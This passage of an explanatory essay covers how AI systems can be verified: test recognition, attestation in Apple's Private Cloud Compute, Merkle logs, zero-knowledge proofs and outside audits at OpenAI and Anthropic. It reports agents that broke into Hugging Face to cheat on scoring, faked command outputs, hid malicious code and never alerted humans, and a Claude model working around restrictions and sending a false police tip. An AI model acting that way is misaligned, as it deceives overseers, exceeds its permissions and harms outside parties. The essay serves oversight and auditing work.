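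This weakens the evidence, and more tests of the same kind can't fix that. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 clean tests, only about 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit. Testers can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but it might recognise a test without mentioning it. Tests built from real past tasks are harder to recognise, and so are checks on a sample of live use, which are the closest equivalent to Waymo's record. Checks on live use can find a failure only after it has happened, and they require someone to read users' conversations.

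### Where the prior comes from

"95 percent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass all the tests less than 5 percent of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that the system's failure rate is below the limit. Calculating that chance requires Bayesian statistics and a prior, which is a probability that someone assigns before seeing the results.

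Suppose a model is either good, failing once in a million tasks, or bad, failing once in 10,000. It then passes 10,000 tests without a failure. A good model would do that 99 percent of the time and a bad one 37 percent of the time. Three people who accept these results but start with different priors end up here:

| Chance that the model is bad, before testing | After 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
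| 1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 90% | 77% |

All three people calculated correctly. The first might well be the developer and the third a worried customer, and the tests so far won't be enough to make them agree. Another 90,000 tests without a failure would, provided the tests resembled real use, because a bad model would almost never pass them all.

*Prior to Trust* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2024) uses the same contrast to distinguish two kinds of trust in AI. In its example, a classifier with a good test record labels both a wolf and a Siberian husky as wolves. Someone who knows nothing about dogs accepts both answers. A dog trainer still thinks the classifier is good overall, but rejects the second answer because she can see that the animal is a husky. The first person's trust rests only on how often the classifier has been right, which Petrolo and colleagues compare to frequentist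 statistics. The trainer also uses her prior knowledge, as a Bayesian does.

Her background knowledge helps because it is correct. Someone who was sure that huskies were wolves would reach the wrong answer by the same method, so a prior needs its own evidence. Waymo has some evidence for a new version of its software, because many earlier versions, approved in a similar way, have driven millions of miles with few injuries. Its low rate of serious injuries is also a good reason to expect few deaths, and a Bayesian can use that rate when the count of deaths is too small to rely on alone. A developer of language models can also point to earlier versions, but this is weaker evidence if each new model can do things that the last one couldn't, such as recognise when it is being tested.

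With either approach, the evidence applies to the version tested. A company can change a model overnight without changing its name, and a user who reaches it over the internet usually can't tell from the answers that it has changed.

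## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: proving which software is running

A company can show auditors one version of its software and run another. The auditors' report would then be accurate but useless to users. The same thing can happen honestly if the company updates its software after an audit. Apple deals with this problem in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Before the phone sends anything, it checks which software the server is running.

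If you ask your phone to summarise a long exchange with your doctor, it may have to send the messages to a server that can run a larger model. Encryption protects the messages on the way, but the server has to decrypt them to summarise them. Apple's 2024 description of the design, *Private Cloud Compute*, points out that a new version of an ordinary cloud service might accidentally start recording users' data, and no outside researcher could tell. Users of such services mostly have to rely on the company's word. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), for example, OpenAI gives eligible business customers "a clear promise" not to keep their prompts after processing them. Such a promise may be honest, and a court may enforce it, but the promise alone doesn't let customers check whether the company is keeping it.

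### How the phone checks a server

PCC relies on hashes. A hash is a number of fixed length, usually 256 bits, that a computer calculates from a file. If one character of the file changes, the hash changes completely, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The check has four steps:

1. **The server measures its software.** It computes hashes of the code it is going to run. Only code that Apple has signed can run, and nobody can add more while the server is on.
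2. **The hardware signs the measurement.** A separate security processor on the chip, the Secure Enclave, protects the server's secret keys from copying. The server presents a signed statement with its measurement and a public key for encrypting requests. This is the attestation.
3. **Apple publishes the measurement.** It goes into a public log, from which Apple can't remove an entry without detection. Apple also publishes the software itself within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant update has come out.
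4. **The phone compares the two.** It checks the server's certificate and looks for the measurement in the log. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The attestation has to cover the encryption key as well as the software. Otherwise a dishonest server could pass on an honest server's measurement together with its own key, and the phone would encrypt the doctor's messages for the wrong machine.

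A researcher can confirm that phones will accept the version of the software she is studying by downloading it, hashing it and finding the same hash in the log. In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced tools for doing this on a Mac and source code for some important components. Researchers have to study the rest as compiled code, which is slower to read. Apple also offered up to $1 million for a serious attack and $100,000 for a way to make a server run code that its attestation doesn't cover.

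The log can't stop Apple from running bad software, but it is a strong deterrent because Apple has a reputation to lose. Apple could log a version that copies messages and use it for weeks before outsiders could read its code. The entry would stay in the log, though, and Apple would have to publish the matching software, or outsiders would see that it hadn't.

Apple also supplies the phone's software, so an iPhone update could in principle leave out the check. Such a change would be hard to hide from everyone, because researchers can inspect iPhone software and Apple has published the source code of the program that does the checking. Still, PCC is more useful to people who worry about a rogue employee or a careless update than to people who think Apple as a whole is out to deceive them.

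### Finding one entry among a million

A phone can't download an entire log for every request. The usual solution is a Merkle tree, which lets the phone confirm that an entry is in the log with very little data.

If a log has eight entries, A to H, the operator hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get AB, CD, EF and GH. Hashing those in pairs gives ABCD and EFGH, and hashing these two together gives a single number, the root. The operator signs and publishes the root.

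To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The phone hashes C and combines the result with D to get CD. It then combines CD with AB to get ABCD, and ABCD with EFGH to get the root. If this matches the published root, C is in the log. To pass off a different entry, the operator would have to find one that led to the same root, which would mean finding two inputs with the same hash.

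This is called an inclusion proof, and it grows very slowly as the log gets longer, because each extra hash doubles the number of entries it can cover. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A similar proof can show that today's log begins with exactly the entries it had yesterday, which means the operator has only added to it.

Neither proof rules out a second log. An operator could show one root to your phone and a different one to researchers, and both trees would pass every check. To catch this, people have to compare the roots they receive, or the phone has to require a signature from someone who keeps only one log.

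### Recording what an agent did

Merkle trees can also protect the record of an AI agent's actions, including the logs that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires. Suppose the invoice agent from the earlier section makes 1,000 payments on Monday, and at midnight the firm sends the root of that day's log to its auditor. On Friday somebody changes a payment of 12,000 euros to 9,000 in the log to hide that it was over the limit. This changes the hash of that entry and every hash above it, including the root, so the root no longer matches the auditor's copy. The auditor needs to keep only 32 bytes a day to detect this. But the firm could have changed any entry before midnight without being detected, so the protection depends on how often it sends the root to the auditor.

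If the agent never logs a payment, the tree has one fewer entry but its root is still valid, so the auditor still needs the bank's record.

Attestation can narrow this gap. The firm could send the agent's payments through a small program that logs each payment before forwarding it to the bank, and have the hardware attest that this program is running. If the program is correct, every payment that went through it has a log entry. But the agent could still make payments by another route, and the log would not include them.

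### Meta, Google and Apple's move to Google's servers

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a similar system, which runs on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Google's version, Private AI Compute, uses Google's own AI chips. The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing it for Google in 2025, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

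| | Apple | Meta | Google, as of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's software | The user's phone | The user's phone | A central system at Google |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Google |
| What outsiders can inspect | The software of every version in use | The programs, for eligible researchers, but not the models or their standing instructions | Hashes of the programs, with wider access planned |

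In Google's system, the phone encrypts its request with a key whose secret half stays in Google's key store. The store decrypts the request only for a server that another Google system has approved after checking its attestation. Anderson and colleagues found that this protects users well against a malicious insider, but users' data could still get out if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They consider this unavoidable because whoever designs a chip can build in a way to leak data. The same is true of Apple, which designs its own chips. But an Apple phone checks the server's software itself, so Apple would leave a public trace if it changed that software, while Google could approve a modified server internally. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestations, which would help.

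Meta's app accepts only log entries that Cloudflare has signed, which reduces the danger of a second log. But the log is a simple list without a Merkle tree, so outsiders have no short proof that it is complete and have to trust Cloudflare or keep their own copies. A log also keeps old versions, including ones with known security holes, so Meta sets expiry dates. Entries for the basic operating system last for weeks, and those for models last for months. Every three hours, Meta also publishes a list of versions that phones should reject.

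Meta's models and their standing instructions appear in the log only as hashes, so an outsider can tell when a model changed but not what it changed to. This omission matters more for an AI service than it would for most software, because the model determines most of what a user gets back.

Apple no longer runs all of PCC on its own machines. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Apple keeps control of the software but now depends on hardware that other companies make and maintain. Apple keeps an append-only list of every machine involved. For parts that could leak users' data, it also requires attestation based on security hardware from at least two independent makers, so that a flaw in one maker's product shouldn't be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation.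 Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview and promised an updated security guide later in the year.

### What an attestation leaves out

An attestation covers only what the hardware measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems that the firm found in Meta's system before launch, eight of them serious. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected part of the server.)

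One serious problem was a settings file that the server loaded after taking its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used the file to load code that copied every message. The attestation would have looked the same with or without the spying code, so in Jacovi and Miller's terms, a user's trust in it would have been unwarranted. Meta now restricts what the file can contain.

The attestation also contained nothing specific to the connection. Someone who broke into one server once could have saved its attestation and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and kept receiving people's messages indefinitely. Now each phone sends a fresh random number that the server must include in its signed attestation, so an old attestation can't be reused for a new connection.

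Meta also relied on the processor's firmware, its built-in software, to report its own security updates. Compromised firmware could have misreported them, so the app now checks a certificate that AMD has signed. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. Trail of Bits describes the problems as gaps in the implementation rather than flaws in the basic idea. That seems right, but users depend on the implementation, and without the audit they would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

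Even a flawless attestation only identifies the software. Suppose the doctor wrote "stop taking the tablets" and the model's summary reads "keep taking the tablets". The phone still accepts the summary, because it came from the model that the server attested to. Someone who reads the published software may well find a line that stores messages, but nobody could find this kind of mistake by reading a model's weights. Somebody has to test the model to learn how often it makes such mistakes. Attestation then shows that the tested model is the one in use, so the results apply to it.

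### Proving an answer without showing the model

An operator can also prove which model produced an answer without relying on special hardware. It first publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof but learns nothing else about the weights.

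In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple way to check a long calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, and each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. Instead, the checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes only about 50 million small multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate versions of this idea that also keep the weights hidden.

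Producing the proof takes much more computation than checking it. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved a run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes on a graphics chip, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 the company Polyhedra reported about 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. At that speed, proving an answer of 300 tokens would take twelve and a half hours. If zkLLM's time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion would need about 19 hours. Better methods and more chips would reduce these times, but they are far longer than the few seconds people expect to wait for an answer.

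Proving only some answers would be more practical. Suppose an operator secretly uses a cheaper model for 1 percent of its answers. If a customer picks 300 past answers at random and demands proofs, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one came from the cheaper model (0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05). The operator would have to commit to all its answers, for example in a Merkle tree, before it knew which ones the customer would pick.

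Unlike PCC, these proofs don't protect the doctor's messages, because the operator still sees the prompt. They also usually use whole numbers, while chips run models with rounded decimals, so the model in the proof can differ slightly from the one that normally runs. Nor does a proof show that the model is good, because the operator can commit to a bad one just as easily.

### Testing for a swapped model

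If a provider offers neither attestations nor proofs, a customer can still look for signs that it has swapped in a different model. She needs a trustworthy copy of the model she was promised, which she can get if the weights are public. She then sends the same prompts many times to her copy and to the provider, and compares the answers.

For example, she might ask each of them 100 times to pick a number from 1 to 10. If her copy picks 7 in 50 of its answers and the provider's model picks it in 30, something is probably different, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 250 such comparisons. Real tests compare whole texts over many prompts. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used this method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) on 31 endpoints, each a particular company's version of one of Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 endpoints differed statistically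 from those of the models Meta had released.

That doesn't mean anyone was cheating. Some companies may have used different settings, or compressed a model to save money by storing each weight with fewer digits. A customer may still want to know, especially if she chose the model because of its published test results.

The method is weak against a provider who swaps models only occasionally. If the provider in the example uses the other model for one request in twenty, its share of 7s falls from 50 percent to 49. To detect that reliably, the customer would need roughly 40,000 answers from each side. Will Cai and colleagues reported in 2025 that tests based only on a model's text are poor at detecting such random swaps, or the use of a compressed version of the same model. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the right model. If the model is closed, the customer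 has no copy to test against, so she can only compare the provider's current answers with earlier ones. The comparison might show that the model has changed, but not whether it was ever the one advertised.

### Chips, buildings and cryptography

Everyone who relies on an attestation trusts the company that made the chip. WhatsApp's app contains a fixed AMD key and accepts any certificate that leads back to it. If AMD issued false certificates, or someone stole the secret half of the key and forged them, the app would accept those too. In theory, a server could avoid this problem by computing on data that stays encrypted throughout. But Anderson and colleagues explain that these methods can handle only simple tasks so far, and running a modern AI model this way takes millions to billions of times more computation. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that users must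 also trust network operators and systems that monitor for abuse.

Physical security matters because someone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat its protections. Researchers reported such attacks on both AMD's and Intel's technology in 2025. Software faults also keep turning up. Google Cloud announced a vulnerability in Intel's firmware in February 2026 and one affecting AMD's system in April.

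Apple designed PCC on the assumption that an attacker might capture a server. For the machines it builds itself, Apple takes detailed images of the components before sealing each machine, and checks them again on arrival while an outside observer watches. An independent relay hides each user's internet address, and requests carry nothing that identifies the user. Even if the hardware protections failed, someone who captured a server would get only a small, roughly random share of requests and would find it very hard to pick out one person's. This depends partly on the relay company not working with the attacker.

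All of this also depends on cryptography, whose security relies on mathematical problems that nobody is known to have solved efficiently, though that can change. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, a hash function that had been widely used for years. Meta's servers use keys based on elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on other things, such as hash functions and problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

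If attackers could forge the chip's signatures, they could make any software look like an approved version. If an operator could produce two programs with the same hash, it could publish the harmless one and run the other. This would be easier than matching the hash of an existing program, because the operator could design both programs. A serious flaw could also make some zero-knowledge proofs forgeable. Companies could fix all of these problems for future connections by switching to new algorithms. But if the encryption failed, anyone who had recorded the traffic between phones and servers could read the old messages, even if every server had deleted them as promised.

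## Outside investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic

Attestation can show which model a server is running, but not how a company trained the model or how the model behaved in the company's internal tests. For that, the public depends almost entirely on testimony, most of it from developers. A developer's account may be true, but it might read much the same if it were false. As with the audits of the invoice agent, an outsider's report should be believed only to the extent that it would have changed if the facts were different. That depends on what the outsider could see and who could stop them from reporting it.

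### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the break-in at the time. It later let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

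Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking tasks themselves had contributed.

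The investigation could establish a good deal about the agents but rather little about OpenAI. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI had investigated it properly or planned the right fixes. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, which METR had earlier said a full investigation should cover. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, although the agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that.

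The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received 1.2 million entries, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files, from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the unreleased research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

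They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that could not be done in the permitted way. ExploitGym's makers think this is true of 30 to 40 percent of its targets. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Between three and six considered alerting a human or reporting what they had seen, but none did.

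### Testing whether the records were complete

A company can mislead investigators with genuine records if it chooses which ones they see. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To test this set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

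OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set, in which they found the likely author of 99 messages out of 100. If the set had included the author for only 95 percent of the messages, a result that good would have come up about 4 percent of the time. The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records, so each could expose gaps in the other, much as the bank's record did for the invoice agent.

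Both records came from OpenAI, and the investigators relied on its word that the transcripts were unredacted. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had also faked the output of a command. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. A tamper-evident log, with its root sent regularly to an outsider, would have reduced that doubt.

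Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The reading agents made mistakes, including inventing differences between two sets of data. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model lied to them.

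This affects some findings more than others. Anyone with the file could count the tens of thousands of messages on the message board. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker, because it depends on an AI model having searched well and reported honestly. An early search for deception missed the faked outputs altogether.

### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, although the investigators had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private version. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on structure and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

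The investigators took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. The admission counts in favour of their honesty, but it is also a reason to expect investigators to be a little gentle with the company in reports of this kind.

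OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The report mentions METR and Redwood's work and says that it informed OpenAI's analysis. The investigators hadn't seen the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their agreement, so the mention doesn't mean that they confirmed OpenAI's account.

### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

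In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police were more troubled by the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable". Anthropic presumably had a record of the action all along, but someone had to read it before the company could report the tip.

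Software is needed to read all the transcripts. Anthropic searched 481 million of them for models that had reached the open internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person spending one minute on each would need about 900 years without sleep. A scan is far quicker, but it may miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to search for, as OpenAI's early search did.

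The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. This should help with incidents a company already knows about, but finding the others requires people who can search the records before anyone has reported a problem.

### Evaluators inside the companies

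Both companies have since agreed to give outside investigators longer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

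| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with access much like an employee's | What each assessor's agreed scope allows |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, independently |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delays | METR's November report came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask for publication to wait |
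| Payment | None, but METR gets free use of Anthropic's models | METR's policy is to take none |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, because its commitment is voluntary | OpenAI, for the same reason |

The written terms look similar. The main difference is that an employee can come across something unexpected, while an assessor with a fixed scope mostly answers questions within that scope. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

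The last row matters because companies sometimes refuse. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together.

### When the evidence is redacted

The French technology site Clubic welcomed the Anthropic arrangement with a headline saying the company wouldn't be able to silence its evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) based this claim on Anthropic having no veto. Three weeks later, METR published a report showing how much a company can withhold even without a veto.

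The report concerned how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews and a study of internal data.

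METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take METR's word that evidence for its conclusion exists, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can recheck Alpöge's proof. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

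The public still learned something from METR's access that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it thought it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

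Anthropic declined to give Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, the full version of METR's report, on the grounds that publication could help other developers. In his letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied that this was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. He has a point, though each extra copy could leak. If the committee gets a copy, somebody other than METR and Anthropic will be able to judge whether the redactions were reasonable.

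### What an auditor can't learn by asking the model

A few years ago, outside evaluators mostly had black-box access. They could send prompts to a model and read its answers, but not see its weights or how the company had made it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that this access alone was not enough for a rigorous audit.

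Suppose a model behaves badly only when a prompt contains a particular string of ten letters. There are about 140 trillion such strings, so trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 4,500 years. An auditor with the model's weights can narrow the search by calculating which changes to a prompt make a bad answer more likely. She can also train the model a little further. If a few hours of training are enough to make it give instructions it used to refuse, it had probably kept the knowledge and learned only to withhold it. These methods may not find the ten letters, but they give her a much better chance than guessing.

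Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see material beyond the model itself, such as its training data, its documentation and the results of the company's own tests. This may be more useful than access to the model. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't prompt the main model, but they learned a great deal about it from records of what it had done. Records of real work also partly avoid the problem that models sometimes recognise tests.

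Black-box testing can still reveal faults, but a report that a model is free of some fault is much weaker evidence if the auditor could only query the model.

Companies reply that weights and training methods are too valuable to hand over. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors work on the company's premises or through restricted tools, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic have now arranged. The companies' worry has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own this year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody got sensitive information. Evaluators who work on a company's own machines hold less material that could be stolen.

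### Grading an audit by what it takes on trust

One "independent" report may rest on a few interviews and another on months of records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for telling them apart. At the lowest level, auditors study particular systems for a limited time and accept much of what the company tells them. Higher levels cover more of the company and rely less on its statements. At the highest, auditors check continuously, and their methods should work even if the company is actively trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a minimum for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

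By this standard, the August investigation at OpenAI was near the bottom. It was short, and OpenAI set its dates. The investigators saw only one transcript from the period between 26 June and 6 July, and they took OpenAI's word that nothing critical had happened then. But they tested for themselves whether the later records were complete, and the first set failed. A single grade for the whole report would hide this difference.

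METR's team at Anthropic is probably closer to the second level, since its members can look around for themselves. But they would still have trouble if the company kept records they didn't know about. The lower levels include the company's honesty in the trusted base, so a high grade should matter most to people who trust the company least.

The grade measures the strength of the evidence, whether or not it favors the company. A very thorough audit could show beyond reasonable doubt that a company is careless.

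### Objections to the auditors

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, answers "No" and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The post came out in September, before Anthropic had published the terms.

SE Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might well have to withdraw.

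METR's defence is strongest on money. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Evidence from another industry suggests that financial independence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied,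 and the factories then polluted less.

METR meets only part of that standard. The companies don't pay it, but they choose it, and nobody routinely repeats its measurements. It also needs their goodwill to keep its access, as the investigators at OpenAI acknowledged. But METR published a higher estimate than the one Anthropic had given the public, and said in its opening paragraph that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. METR probably wouldn't have done either if it were afraid of Anthropic.

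The objection that outside investigators lack authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them. METR can publish its findings, which may embarrass a company into acting, but it can't order anyone to stop training a model.

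Six people can't watch everything at a company like Anthropic. They can learn a lot by sampling, since 100 random messages were enough to show that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. But, as with the invoice agent's payments, a sample can easily miss something rare, such as a single false tip among hundreds of millions of transcripts. More money can pay for more evaluators, but training them takes time, and METR already appears in both columns of the table above.

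Access is also of limited use to people who don't know what to measure. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Accountants check figures against rules shared across their profession, but METR had to develop its own way to measure the speed of AI research. Its estimate for Anthropic's models on the main benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer.

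Auditors can answer some questions without a new science, however, because they have long experience with people and records. They can check whether a company ran the tests cited in its safety case, whether it told the public about every incident it knew of, and whether anyone overruled staff who wanted to delay a release.

### The White House deadline

Some of this may soon become routine. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The US administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

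Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check the controls against. The companies will presumably also pay the auditors they choose, as the factories in Gujarat did. METR may not fit the role because it takes no payment, although Anthropic describes the pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators".

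Existing standards for auditors cover only part of the job. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. A company could have excellent procedures that still cannot control its model. The levels that Brundage and colleagues propose come closer to what readers of an audit need to know, but no company has to use them.

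In the United States, the auditors of listed companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work and can bar them from practising. Congress created the board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts while earning about a million dollars a week from the company.
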